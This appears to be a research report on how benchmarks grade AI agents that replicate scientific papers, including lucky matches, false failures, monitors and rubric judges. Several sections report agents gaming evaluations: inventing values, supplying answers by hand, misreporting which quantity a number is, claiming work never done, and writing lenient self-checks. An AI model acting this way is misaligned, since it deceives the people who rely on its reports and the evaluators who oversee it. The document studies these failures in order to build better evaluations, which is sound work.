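In one annotated run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was replicating a 2024 paper by Baron and colleagues on gas flowing out of galaxies. The paper splits the gas's light into a narrow and a broad component to measure the gas that produces the broad one. The agent first fitted both components roughly correctly. A later task required it to reuse those fits, but it wrote new code that fitted a single component and recorded the broad one as undetected. When it calculated the outflow rate, it combined the brightness, radius and velocity of the broad component with the dust correction and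 gas density of the narrow one.

Ye and colleagues present this run as a conceptual failure but do not say whether its outflow rate fell within the tolerance. In the agent's code, the mass of gas is proportional to the dust-corrected brightness divided by the density. If the dust correction and the density were both too low by the same factor, the errors would cancel and such a mix-up could go unnoticed.

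In another annotated run, the mistake did show in the numbers. o3 had to compare models of increasing complexity for calibrating a radio receiver, but it used the wrong measure of error and a different formula from the one printed in the paper. Its scores rose quickly to a peak and then declined slowly, as they should have, but the peak was in the wrong place and the values did not match. The paper's author still credited it with capturing the "spirit" of the task. This run would fail a numerical comparison, but a grader who looked only at the curve's general shape might pass it.

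Ye and colleagues write that the procedural errors lead to failed replications, which suggests that most of these errors did not produce matching numbers. The risk that a faulty method gives the right number is greatest when the published result depends little on the method, and reviewers' ratings of whole runs don't show how common such results are.

### Supplying the answer by hand

An agent can also build the expected outcome into the experiment. Falck and colleagues found examples when they examined individual runs by hand, on the tasks where their own agent, Faraday, had the largest lead over the best run by Claude or Codex. An LLM judge scored the figures from these runs with a rubric, so no agent had to match a published number.

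| Original paper | What the figure tests | What the weaker run did |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft | Whether skills learned while exploring help with new crafting tasks | Supplied a ready-made library that included skills for solving the target tasks |
| Darwin-Gödel Machine, a search for better coding agents | Whether the improvements it discovers work with other models, benchmarks and programming languages | Wrote a supposedly discovered agent by hand and skipped the search |
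| A 2002 paper on LSTMs, neural networks that process sequences | Whether trained networks can generate regularly timed pulses | Steered the network with its starting values and extra training objectives, then picked a saved version that showed the desired result |
| ChemVAE, a model that generates molecules | Whether a search through the model's learned space finds high-scoring molecules | Took every molecule in the figure from the dataset instead of generating it |

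In the Voyager run, the library already contained the solutions, so the figure could look right even if the agent had learned nothing from exploration. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* includes an audit for statistical results that an agent typed into its code without computing them. An audit like this might not catch the problem, because the Voyager run could compute its results without testing the Voyager paper's claim.

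Faraday came close to a similar shortcut on the LSTM task. When training failed, its coding tool tried to set the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a training procedure that worked.

These examples show that agents do this, but not how often, because Falck and colleagues chose the cases most favourable to their own agent. They also don't show that the weaker runs would have passed a test of the end result. The judge, which could read the code, scored those runs lower than Faraday's, and resemblance to the original figure is only one of the five things it assesses.

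Working code is also weak evidence of a sound experiment in original research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and had the papers' authors review the results. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in model credits for each question. It did all the engineering without human help, but these reviewers rejected both of its papers, rating them 2 and 1 out of 6.

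The agents proposed ideas similar to the authors' but dismissed them after testing them on small datasets that were hand-picked or synthetic. They then presented the weak negative results as substantive findings. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, showed nearly all the same weaknesses on one of the questions.

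Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. The task was also harder than replication, where the published paper supplies most of the design. But an agent replicating a paper still has to make design choices when the description is vague or the full experiment is too expensive. After a poor choice, the agent's code can run and produce the results it reports without testing the paper's claim.

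### A real result for a different quantity

Sometimes the calculation is sound but the agent reports the wrong number from its files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied this in papers that nine AI agents had written for the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. The agents did original research, so there were no published answers to match. The researchers tried to trace each of 256 numbers from 18 of the papers to the experiment it was supposed to describe.

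Of these numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 were traceable and 53 were unsupported. Of the unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files as a different quantity, and only six didn't appear there at all. The sample over-represents numbers that are easy to trace. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values from the wrong source.

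One paper presented a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its proposed method. Others reported the result of a single run as an average over several. The same mistakes could produce a lucky match in a replication. If a paper's new method scores 81.0% and its baseline scores 80.6%, an agent that submits the baseline's score by mistake will pass if the grader allows a difference of half a point.

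Checking that a number appears somewhere in the agent's output is almost useless for catching unsupported numbers, since it accepted between 87% and 95% of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the result files. It then repeats the search with slightly altered numbers, to see whether the match could be a coincidence. People judged that 78 of the 85 numbers it certified were traceable. However, it certified only about a quarter of all the results, and most of the rest were traceable too. Even a certified number may come from an unsound experiment, because the program checks only where the number came from.

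The benchmark's own judge found many differences between what the papers described and what the agents had done. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions when there had been nine. Such differences may barely change a result, so comparing final numbers would often miss them. The agents failed 52% of the judge's checks on whether the code matched the paper, but only 1% of its checks for hard-coded values. GPT-6 Astra failed none of the code-matching checks, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28%, and six others failed between 56% and 84%. A second judge was much more lenient, so the exact rates depend on the judge.

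### Asking for numbers that depend on the skipped step

A benchmark builder can make a wrong method easier to detect by asking for several linked results. In the example with the missing filter, the agent passed because the grader checked only the median. Suppose the 300 unreliable stars have an average recorded speed of 300 kilometres per second.

| Quantity | With the filter | Without the filter | Tolerance | Does the agent pass? |
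|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median speed | 50.0 | 50.4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 25th percentile of speed | 43.3 | 43.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Mean speed | 50.0 | 57.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Number of stars | 9,700 | 10,000 | 0 | No |

The mean and the count both reveal the missing filter, but the 25th percentile doesn't, because the bad stars affect it as little as they affect the median. Extra numbers help only if the likely mistakes would change at least one of them. The nine black-hole values in ReplicationBench, for example, could all still come out right despite a small mistake in constructing the curve they come from.

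Intermediate values are particularly useful for catching errors that cancel. In the survey example, a grader who also asked for the number of objects before the correction would receive 1,250 instead of 1,000. The galaxy paper provides an example from a real benchmark. One of its tasks requires the effect of dust on the narrow and broad components separately, and the agent had no values to report for the broad one. An end-result grader could therefore have caught the problem at that stage, whatever the final outflow rate was.

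ReplicationBench scores each task separately, so an agent can fail an intermediate task and still earn credit for a later one. Ye and colleagues record which tasks depend on earlier ones, so a stricter rule could withhold credit for an answer until the agent has passed the tasks it depends on. That would remove some lucky matches, but a sound attempt could then lose most of its credit if the tolerance on one early task were too tight.

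Comparing whole tables provides many linked values to check with little extra work. The 222 tables in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* contain 14,214 values, an average of 64 per table, and the agent writes one script for each table. Many tables report the number of observations, which would reveal a missing filter. The study gives an A to a value within 2% of the original and a B to one within 20%. A count of 10,000 instead of 9,700 is 3.1% too high, so it would get a B. The B would hardly affect the table's average grade, but it would trigger a separate step in which a model compares the agent's code with the original code to find the cause of the difference.

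Checking linked values is less likely to catch an agent that supplied the answer by hand, as in the Voyager run, because the same ready-made library can produce all of them. The grader would have to ask for something that only the missing process could generate, such as results for target tasks that the agent didn't know about when it wrote the library.

Agents could use intermediate values to check their own work, but they often don't. In the tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, the most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the whole method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers.

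### How many matching answers come from unsound methods?

Answering this directly would require an expert to check the method behind each submitted number that matches the published one. The reviewers for Ye and colleagues rated whole runs, each covering several tasks. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* examines the causes of differences, so it leaves out values within 2% of the original. Falck and colleagues selected extreme cases. None of these studies gives the share of matching numbers that came from unsound methods.

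*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides data for a rough comparison, though it grades conclusions, not all of which are numbers. The benchmark has 461 tasks from 51 AI papers. In each task, the agent gets a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It has to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and state a conclusion that answers the question. An LLM judge compares the design, code and conclusion with the originals, and a separate program tests whether the code runs on a clean machine.

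The best-performing agent, which used o3-mini, reached the correct conclusion on 21.0% of tasks. It got the design, code and conclusion all fully right on only 1.4% of tasks, or about one in 15 of those where its conclusion was correct. For an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures are 13.4% and 0.7%, or about one in 19. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same agent software reached the correct conclusion on 13.8% of tasks and never got all three parts right.

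These ratios exaggerate the share of unsound methods. An attempt that misses one design variable is not graded fully correct, even if that variable has no bearing on the conclusion, and the judge may mark down a reasonable design that differs from the original paper's. Some conclusions are also easy to guess, and Kon and colleagues report that agents often gave plausible answers without running the experiment.

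They also show how quickly scores fall as the grader adds requirements. On the tasks whose code they ran, the average score was 20.6% after a check for forbidden shortcuts. It fell to 3.7% when the design and the conclusion both had to be correct, 0.4% when the code also had to be correct, and 0.2% when it also had to run. Part of the fall is expected, since adding a requirement can only lower the score. But code that ran did not always implement the experiment correctly. With Amazon's Nova Pro model, the code ran on 27% of the 56 tasks tested and was incorrect in all of those cases.

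All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. More capable agents should run more of the experiments properly, which would raise the share of correct conclusions that come from a sound method, but the EXP-Bench results can't show by how much.

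## Can correct work be marked wrong?

Graders can mark correct work wrong, which lowers an agent's score. The best-documented cases come from CORE-Bench, where the agent has the authors' code. In late 2025, the benchmark's team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 42% of the hard tasks using the team's own software, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, got 78%, and noticed that the grading program was rejecting correct answers. In December 2025, after three days of checking, the team raised the score to 95% and declared the benchmark solved. Sayash Kapoor, one of its creators, described the corrections in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

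The team found grading errors in nine tasks. They reviewed the agent's answers to eight of them by hand and accepted them, and they removed the ninth task because its code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works. The two scores on the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, correspond to 35 of 45 tasks before the correction and 42 of 44 after it, so one of the nine must already have counted as a pass. Only two of the ten tasks that the program had marked as failed were the agent's own failures. The causes were software packages that it couldn't get to work together and results that it didn't identify correctly.

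Some of the errors affected results that don't vary between runs, so the range that Siegel and colleagues calculated from three runs is a single point. Computers store a limited number of digits, so even the order in which numbers are added can change the last digit. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. More runs on the same machine would not have widened the range, because they would have given the same result.

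Other tasks were underspecified. Their questions had more than one valid reading, but the benchmark accepted only one answer. Opus 4.5 often used a correct technique that differed slightly from the one the team expected.

### Stronger agents suffer more false failures

These errors had gone largely unnoticed while the best agents scored around 20%. Suppose that 8 of 44 tasks reject all correct work and that an agent is equally likely to do correct work on every task. An agent that does correct work 20% of the time would fail about 37 tasks, fewer than two of them unfairly. One that does correct work 95% of the time would fail about ten, nearly eight of them unfairly. It would score 78%, the same as Opus 4.5 before the correction, and even a perfect agent would score only 82%.

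Lucky matches, by contrast, make up a larger share of a weak agent's passes than of a strong agent's. A benchmark can therefore score weak agents too high and strong ones too low, which makes progress look slower than it is.

The leaderboard gives a hand-checked score of 95% for Opus 4.5 but no hand-checked score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 62% in Claude Code. Comparing 95% with 62% would exaggerate the gap if some of Sonnet's failures were also unfair. The automatic scores, 78% for Opus and 62% for Sonnet, are a fairer comparison.

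### Where false failures come from

CORE-Bench agents run existing code, so they avoid many of the problems of writing their own. The table lists the main causes of false failures and whether a benchmark builder could find each one by rerunning the original code.

| Cause | Example | Would rerunning the code reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | A neural network starts training from different random values | Yes, with enough runs |
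| Software or hardware | A newer version of a library has a different default setting | Only on a different set-up |
| Missing details | The paper doesn't say which version of a statistic it reports | No |
| Several defensible choices | Two reasonable ways of treating missing survey answers | No |
| Error in the published value | The paper contains a typing mistake | Yes, if someone compares the output with the paper |

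Siegel and colleagues list technical causes, including unstated library versions, different processors and operating systems, and old libraries that don't work on new hardware. They also looked at a 2022 event in which independent researchers tried to reproduce machine-learning papers. Only 18 of the 28 papers with code and data were completely reproducible. In six cases, the researchers could not fully reproduce the results even after talking to the original authors. If the authors' own code doesn't give the published number, an agent that follows the paper faithfully may miss it too. CORE-Bench avoids this problem by using the code's output as the correct answer.

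Copying results from a paper can also introduce mistakes into the answer key. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* used a language model to read the published tables. A manual check of 24 tables found occasional errors in the second or third decimal place, all in tables that were printed sideways or ran over several pages.

Defensible choices are harder to deal with because there may be no single correct answer. After its work on replication, the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes reproducible research, began building a benchmark for this problem. According to the center's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), the benchmark will test whether agents handle such choices in a consistent, justified and transparent way.

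### Did o3's calibration run deserve to fail?

In one borderline case, o3 replicated the "spirit" of a ReplicationBench task but missed the numbers. The task comes from a 2021 paper by Roque and colleagues on calibrating a radio receiver. To decide how many parameters the calibration needs, they calculate the Bayesian evidence for models of increasing complexity. Evidence measures how well a model predicts the data, averaged over all the parameter values it allows. It rises steeply while extra parameters are useful and then declines slowly, a shape the reviewer calls an Occam's cliff.

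For a model with *M* parameters and *N* data points, o3 calculated

−(*N*/2) · ln(RSS/*N*) − (*M*/2) · ln *N*.

RSS is the residual sum of squares, the total squared difference between the model and the data. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalizes each parameter. This is a form of the Bayesian information criterion, a common approximation to the evidence.

There is a reasonable case for passing the run. Researchers often use this criterion to choose between models, which was the purpose of the calculation. The reviewer had not specified a formula in the task instructions. The approximation leaves out terms in the full evidence, so o3 would probably have missed the published values even if everything else had been right. The reviewer, quoted by Ye and colleagues, found it notable that o3 had produced the right general shape, which "is not trivial".

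However, o3 had the paper, which prints the evidence equation in full. o3's result also peaked in the wrong place. The peak shows how many parameters to use, so anyone relying on that result would have chosen the wrong model. Matching the general shape is weaker evidence of success, because many formulas that reward fit and penalize complexity would produce it. With 100 data points, the penalty in o3's score is 2.3 per extra parameter, so adding one raises the score only if it reduces the RSS by at least 4.5%. The score therefore rises while parameters improve the fit substantially and falls slowly once they don't.

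The answer probably deserved to fail, mainly because its peak was in the wrong place. If the peak had been in the right place, a grader comparing evidence values would have failed a usable answer. A separate task could be to find the best number of parameters, but a small whole number is much easier to guess than a list of evidence values.

### Rebuilding 48 social-science papers

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* examines how often agents fail to reproduce published results and why. Kohler and colleagues started with 109 papers from the Institute for Replication, which organizes checks of social-science research. Human checkers had fully reproduced 59 of them from the original code, and 48 of those had usable data and tables.

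The agent received the data, the description of the methods, and blank copies of the tables to fill in. It worked in Python, while most of the original code was in Stata or R, so differences between statistical packages were hard to avoid.

Kohler and colleagues checked whether each regression coefficient had the right sign, how many of the original standard errors separated it from the published value, and how large the difference was as a percentage. The percentage determined a letter grade. Beyond the A and B bands, a value within 40% got a C, one within 60% got a D, and anything further away or with the wrong sign got an E. For published values very close to zero, they used the absolute difference, because a tiny discrepancy there can be a huge percentage.

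The table shows the results for coefficients. The first three columns of figures leave out coefficients that the agent didn't produce, while the last counts them as failures.

| Agent | Right sign | Within 2% | Off by more than 300% | Right sign, counting missing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 91% | 43% | 4% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 85% | 38% | 10% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 85% | 34% | 13% | 75% |
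| GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent | 78% | 21% | 16% | 58% |

Guessing that every coefficient is positive would get 68% of the signs right, so a matching sign is weak evidence of a good replication. Counting missing values as failures also affects the ranking, putting Claude Opus 4.6 slightly ahead of the best GPT-5.4 set-up.

### Was it the agent or the paper?

The model that compared the new code with the original found between 374 and 494 discrepancies for each set-up and traced more than three-quarters of them to a specific source. The largest group came from papers that left out details or contradicted their own code. The second-largest came from the agents' mistakes, which made up a much smaller share for the strongest agents. The rest came from missing data and from errors in the descriptions given to the agents.

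One paper didn't say which codes its data used for political parties. Claude Code assumed that Democrats were coded as 100, but the correct code was 200, and its table got a C. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode assumed 200 and got a B. Another paper reported an F-statistic, a measure used in significance tests, without saying which version. Claude Code used the one its Python library provided and got a D, while GPT-5.4 reconstructed the version the original Stata program calculated and got a B.

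The paper is partly at fault in both cases, but a careful researcher can sometimes fill such gaps, for example by looking up a well-known politician's party code. If a paper leaves five choices open and the agent has an 80% chance of making each one as the authors did, it will match all five only about 33% of the time. Some of an honest agent's matches will also depend on luck.

The same agent may also fill a gap differently from one run to the next. Kohler and colleagues reran 20 papers twice with two of the agents. Between any two runs, about half of the coefficients differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. Ordinary regressions on fixed data give the same answer every time, so most of this variation probably came from the agents making different choices. The average grades were more stable, and over 80% of tables stayed within one grade across the three runs.

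The division of blame between agents and papers is only approximate, because a language model assigned it. For one political-science table, several agents replaced the original method for estimating indirect effects with a simpler calculation. The model classified Claude Code's substitution as a failure to follow instructions, but attributed similar substitutions by other agents to the paper. In a revised version of the study, Kohler and colleagues changed their statement that the analysis "reveals" these causes to say that it "suggests" them.

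Gaps in the papers also can't explain why GPT-5.4 did so much better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, because it worked from the same papers and descriptions in both.

### When agreeing with the paper is the wrong answer

All of these benchmarks treat the published result, or the output of the original code, as correct. *ReplicatorBench* instead uses the conclusions of human teams who tested published claims on new data. Its 39 studies come from SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA. Each team decided in advance what would count as a successful replication, such as a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The claim met the team's criteria in 20 studies and failed in the other 19.

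If the published claims were the answer key, an agent that always reached the same conclusion as the human team would score 51%, while an agent that confirmed every claim without doing any analysis would score 100%. If the human team's conclusions were the key, the first agent would score 100% and the second 51%.

The benchmark divides the work into three stages, with 3,128 checkpoints in total:

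1. In the extraction stage, the agent identifies the claim and method in the paper and searches the web for new data.
2. In the generation stage, it writes a plan and carries out the analysis. The benchmark supplies the data at this point, so a failed search doesn't prevent the agent from continuing.
3. In the interpretation stage, it compares its results with the criteria and decides whether the claim holds.

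An LLM judge scores most of the checkpoints, but the final conclusion can be compared directly with the human team's.

| Model | Found all the required data sources | Score for running the analysis | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16% | 95% | 77% |
| o3 | 16% | 95% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 80% | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 69% | 49% |

GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than an agent that always confirmed the claim. GPT-5 and o3 were equally good at running the analysis, but GPT-5 reached the correct conclusion on four more studies. Code can run without an error and still give the wrong answer. In one run, an agent reached the wrong conclusion because it loaded a file with almost the same name as the one it needed.

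ReplicatorBench can also mark correct work wrong. With a significance threshold of 0.05, a small and defensible difference in the analysis could move a p-value from 0.049 to 0.051 and reverse the conclusion. It counts an inconclusive answer as wrong, even though that may be the honest response when the code won't run. The scores for individual stages depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4o gave o3's plans an average of 84%, while GPT-5 gave them 54%.

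### Fixing false failures without passing more bad work

Running the original code more times helps when the results vary at random. For results that don't vary, the benchmark builder has to change the machine or the software version, or add a small margin for rounding. A margin of one part in a million would prevent most failures caused by rounding and would accept almost no wrong answers.

Allowing for different methods is riskier because a wider tolerance also passes more faulty answers. Suppose faulty answers are spread evenly between 50% below and 50% above the published value. A tolerance of 1% either way would pass 2% of them, and a tolerance of 5% would pass 10%. Accepting several specific answers, such as both versions of an F-statistic, would usually add less risk than accepting a range wide enough to include them all.

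Automatic unit corrections have a similar drawback. Before grading, Kohler and colleagues' program can rescale a result that differs from the published one by roughly a power of ten. This fixes unit mismatches, such as dollars and cents, but it can also cause a result to be marked correct when the agent misplaced the decimal point.

Clarifications from the papers' authors, like those in PaperBench, can prevent correct work from being marked wrong without a wider tolerance. They also make a match depend less on guessing what the authors did. But a clarification can reveal too much. If it states how many observations remain after filtering, for example, the agent can try different filters until it gets that number. Clarifications also make the test easier, because dealing with an incomplete description is part of replicating a paper.

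Checking failures by hand corrected the CORE-Bench score without loosening the automatic test, but it can't remove lucky matches. In the earlier example, an agent scores 22% when 20% of its attempts are sound. A reviewer who checks only the failures will find the two sound attempts that the program rejected and raise the score to 24%, further from the true 20%. To correct both kinds of error, the reviewer also needs to check a random sample of the passes.

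## Can the method be checked without a human-written rubric?

A rubric written by experts is the most expensive way to check an agent's method, and researchers have tried several cheaper ones. The cheapest keeps the numerical comparison and adds a monitor, a language model that checks the trace of a run for signs that the agent got its answer without doing the work.

### Adding a monitor to the numerical grade

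Ye and colleagues write that prompted monitors "can easily catch most instances of cheating" in ReplicationBench, particularly guessed answers, and they recommend penalizing cheating automatically. But they don't report what fraction of cheating the monitors miss or what fraction of honest runs they wrongly flag.

The claim is plausible for guessing, because a guess usually leaves visible evidence. Experts caught agents submitting invented values in early runs, and some agents falsely said they had obtained a result by "visual inspection". A monitor doesn't need expertise in astrophysics to detect that an agent did no calculation before giving such an answer.

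Mistaken methods are harder to spot because noticing them often takes an expert in the field. Ye and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to label traces by type of failure, but experts had already read traces and identified the types.

A monitor's usefulness also depends on the agent. Earlier, a weak agent made 1,000 attempts and earned 143 of its 211 passes, while a strong agent earned 760 of its 776. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the undeserved passes and wrongly flags 5% of the earned ones.

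| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Undeserved passes removed | 54 of 68 | 13 of 16 |
| Earned passes removed by mistake | 7 of 143 | 38 of 760 |
| Share of remaining passes that the agent earned | 91%, up from 68% | 99.6%, up from 98% |
| Score | 15%, down from 21% | 73%, down from 78% |
| True share of sound attempts | 15% | 80% |

The monitor corrects the weak agent's score almost exactly, but it makes the strong agent's score less accurate because it removes three of that agent's earned passes for every undeserved one. As agents improve, the false-alarm rate therefore becomes more important than the catch rate.

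A monitor takes little compute because it only has to read the runs whose results match the paper's, and it can read each run once instead of making a separate decision for every leaf of a rubric.

### Making honesty a condition of passing

A more demanding check gives no credit to a submission that fails an integrity test. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this approach to grade original research. They asked scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to state what a successful follow-up would need. Claude Opus 5 turned the answers into draft rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. Nine agents then wrote a paper on each topic and submitted it with their code and logs.

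A submission is valid only if it is honest, includes everything the task required, and reaches the scientific standard that the scientist set. Of the 135 submissions, 21 were honest, one included everything required, and none reached the scientific standard. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the honest submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four.

An agent that ran no experiment and printed the paper's table of results could earn a third of the credit under the small invented rubric discussed earlier, but would earn none under the rule used by Lee and colleagues.

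The most common integrity failures were differences between the paper and the code (90 submissions), reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85), and claims of work that the agent had not done (68). Only two submissions presented hard-coded results as if the agent had computed them, so a monitor that looked only for hard-coded results would have missed nearly all of the problems.

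These rates come from original research, where agents write a full paper and have more chances to make false claims than when they fill in a form with numbers. But replication benchmarks could use many of the same questions. For example, a grader doesn't need an expert's reference solution to check whether each submitted number appears in the logs of the run that supposedly produced it.

A strict gate can also reject honest work. Suppose it has 20 items, and the judge wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time. An honest submission then has only a 36% chance of passing all 20. Lee and colleagues reduce this risk by judging each submission four times and passing an item if at least three judgements are favourable. If the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly failing a sound item falls to 1.4%, and the chance of passing all 20 rises to 75%.

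However, strictness doesn't explain most of the failures. If Lee and colleagues had required a submission to pass only 90% of the integrity checks, 31 submissions would have passed instead of 21, and six of the nine agents would still have had no passing submissions. The choice of judge could also matter, because GPT-6 Astra graded every submission, including its own, which passed the integrity check more often than any other agent's.

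Agents' own checks are a poor replacement for an outside judge. Lee and colleagues read 64 traces by hand and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In one, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule and then wrote a program to check that everything had run. The program used the same incomplete schedule, so it reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete.

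The grading took about 63 hours in total, or about 28 minutes per submission. The agents' work took 1,943 hours, so grading added only 3% to the running time.

### Can a model write the rubric?

Neither a monitor nor an integrity gate checks whether the agent followed a particular paper's method. That check requires criteria specific to the paper, which a model can write for a small fraction of what experts cost.

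In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write rubrics for grading reproductions of experiments. They had two models write rubrics in four different set-ups, then checked whether the criteria had similar meanings to those in reference rubrics and whether both rubrics gave similar scores to the same work. In the best set-up, the agreement between scores came close to a human baseline. The similarity between criteria improved less, so a machine-written rubric may give a reasonable total score using criteria that an expert would not have chosen.

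Hong and colleagues also found that machine-written rubrics were often too fine-grained, favoured high scores, and adapted less well to a paper's field. The excessive detail could itself inflate scores. Suppose an expert's rubric has ten criteria and an attempt meets four. If a model adds 20 minor criteria, such as the batch size and the number of training rounds, and the attempt meets 18 of those, its score rises from 40% to 73%. The ranking of agents might stay the same, but a fixed pass mark would be easier to reach.

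Tests outside replication have produced less favourable results. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers to ordinary requests, including chat, coding and science questions, in which people had already chosen the better answer. Models then had to pick the answer people had chosen, using no rubric, a rubric they had written themselves, or one written by people.

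| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

A coin toss would score 50%. Some scores are lower because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Across seven models, human-written rubrics scored 22 to 28 points higher than the models' own. More computing power didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 58% with its own rubrics however many times it refined them, but 75% with just two criteria from a human-written one.

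The model-written rubrics often left out requirements that the request didn't state. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3%. The same problem could arise in replication when the data are missing and the correct response is to say so. A rubric written on the assumption that the task is possible would favour an invented number.

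A rubric is easier to write for a replication than for a one-line request, because the paper states much of the required method, while most of the request's requirements have to be inferred. The gap in RubricBench may also be exaggerated, because people supplied both the preferred answers and the better rubrics. These two factors may explain why Hong and colleagues found closer agreement, though a model still can't include a step that the paper leaves out.

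### A better alarm than target

A rubric can agree reasonably well with an expert's and still be a poor guide to improvement. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested this on 105 health questions in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. For each question, they had GPT-5.6 Terra write an answer, then change it as little as possible to meet every criterion in a machine-written rubric. They then counted how many more of the expert's criteria the new answer met.

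They measure transfer as the net number of expert criteria that changed from fail to pass, divided by the number the original answer failed. For example, if an answer failed four expert criteria before the edit and three afterwards, transfer is 25%.

The transfer was 11% with rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, and not clearly different from zero with rubrics from two other models. But when Skalnes and colleagues edited answers to fail every machine-written criterion, the answers no longer met 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met before.

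Part of this difference is unsurprising, since an answer that fails every item on any sensible checklist will probably be bad in most other ways too. In practice, a machine-written rubric may detect that an agent's work has become much worse, but an agent that learns to satisfy the rubric may hardly improve by an expert's standard. Older measures of rubric quality gave all three models middling scores and did not show this difference. The pattern held for most, but not all, of the models whose answers Skalnes and colleagues edited. Nobody has yet run the test on replications.

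A small amount of human grading can help correct a machine-written rubric. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested several rubrics on 72 reports, of which 24 were correct. The share of correct reports that passed ranged from about 4% to 96% depending on what the rubric's checks required, whereas changing the judge model usually moved it by only a few points. After seeing 36 correctly labeled reports, the model that wrote one of the rubrics learned to treat advice on fixing the problems as optional. A benchmark builder could correct a rubric in a similar way with a few dozen hand-graded replications.

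The same model should also write all the rubrics in a comparison. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites evidence that one model's rubrics are consistent with each other but differ considerably from another model's.

### How Replica's judge works

Replica, the set of tasks that Falck and colleagues built, relies entirely on machine-written rubrics. It has 310 tasks from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers and the 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to science. Preparing and grading a task takes five steps:

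1. Gemini 2.5 Pro finds a figure that presents results and removes it from the paper. A person checks every task.
2. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for the task from a short set of general instructions. It doesn't see the original figure, so it has to concentrate on the paper's claim instead of details such as axis ranges and exact values.
3. The agent tries to recreate the figure. It doesn't see the rubric. If the full experiment won't fit into an hour, it should run the most faithful smaller version.
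4. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, acts as the judge. It receives the rubric, the original figure, the agent's code and its history, and the full trace. It has up to ten minutes and the same computing resources as the agent, so it can rerun parts of the code.
5. The judge gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of five qualities, and the average is the final score.

The five qualities are how closely the figure resembles the original, how well the results support the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted with integrity.

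A judge that can rerun code has an advantage over one that only reads, because it can expose a program that doesn't produce the results the agent reported. The averaging is a weakness, because integrity counts for only a fifth of the score. A run that scores 0 for integrity and 0.9 for everything else gets 0.72, more than an honest run that scores 0.7 throughout. A judge that notices cheating will probably lower the other scores too, but the formula doesn't require it. Replica could avoid the problem by making integrity a condition of passing, as Lee and colleagues do.

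### How well does the judge agree with people?

Falck and colleagues had 19 experts rank six runs at a time, without telling them which agent had produced each one. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of runs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

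| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself, on a second attempt | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simpler judge with itself, on a second attempt | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge and a person | 0.15 | 58% |

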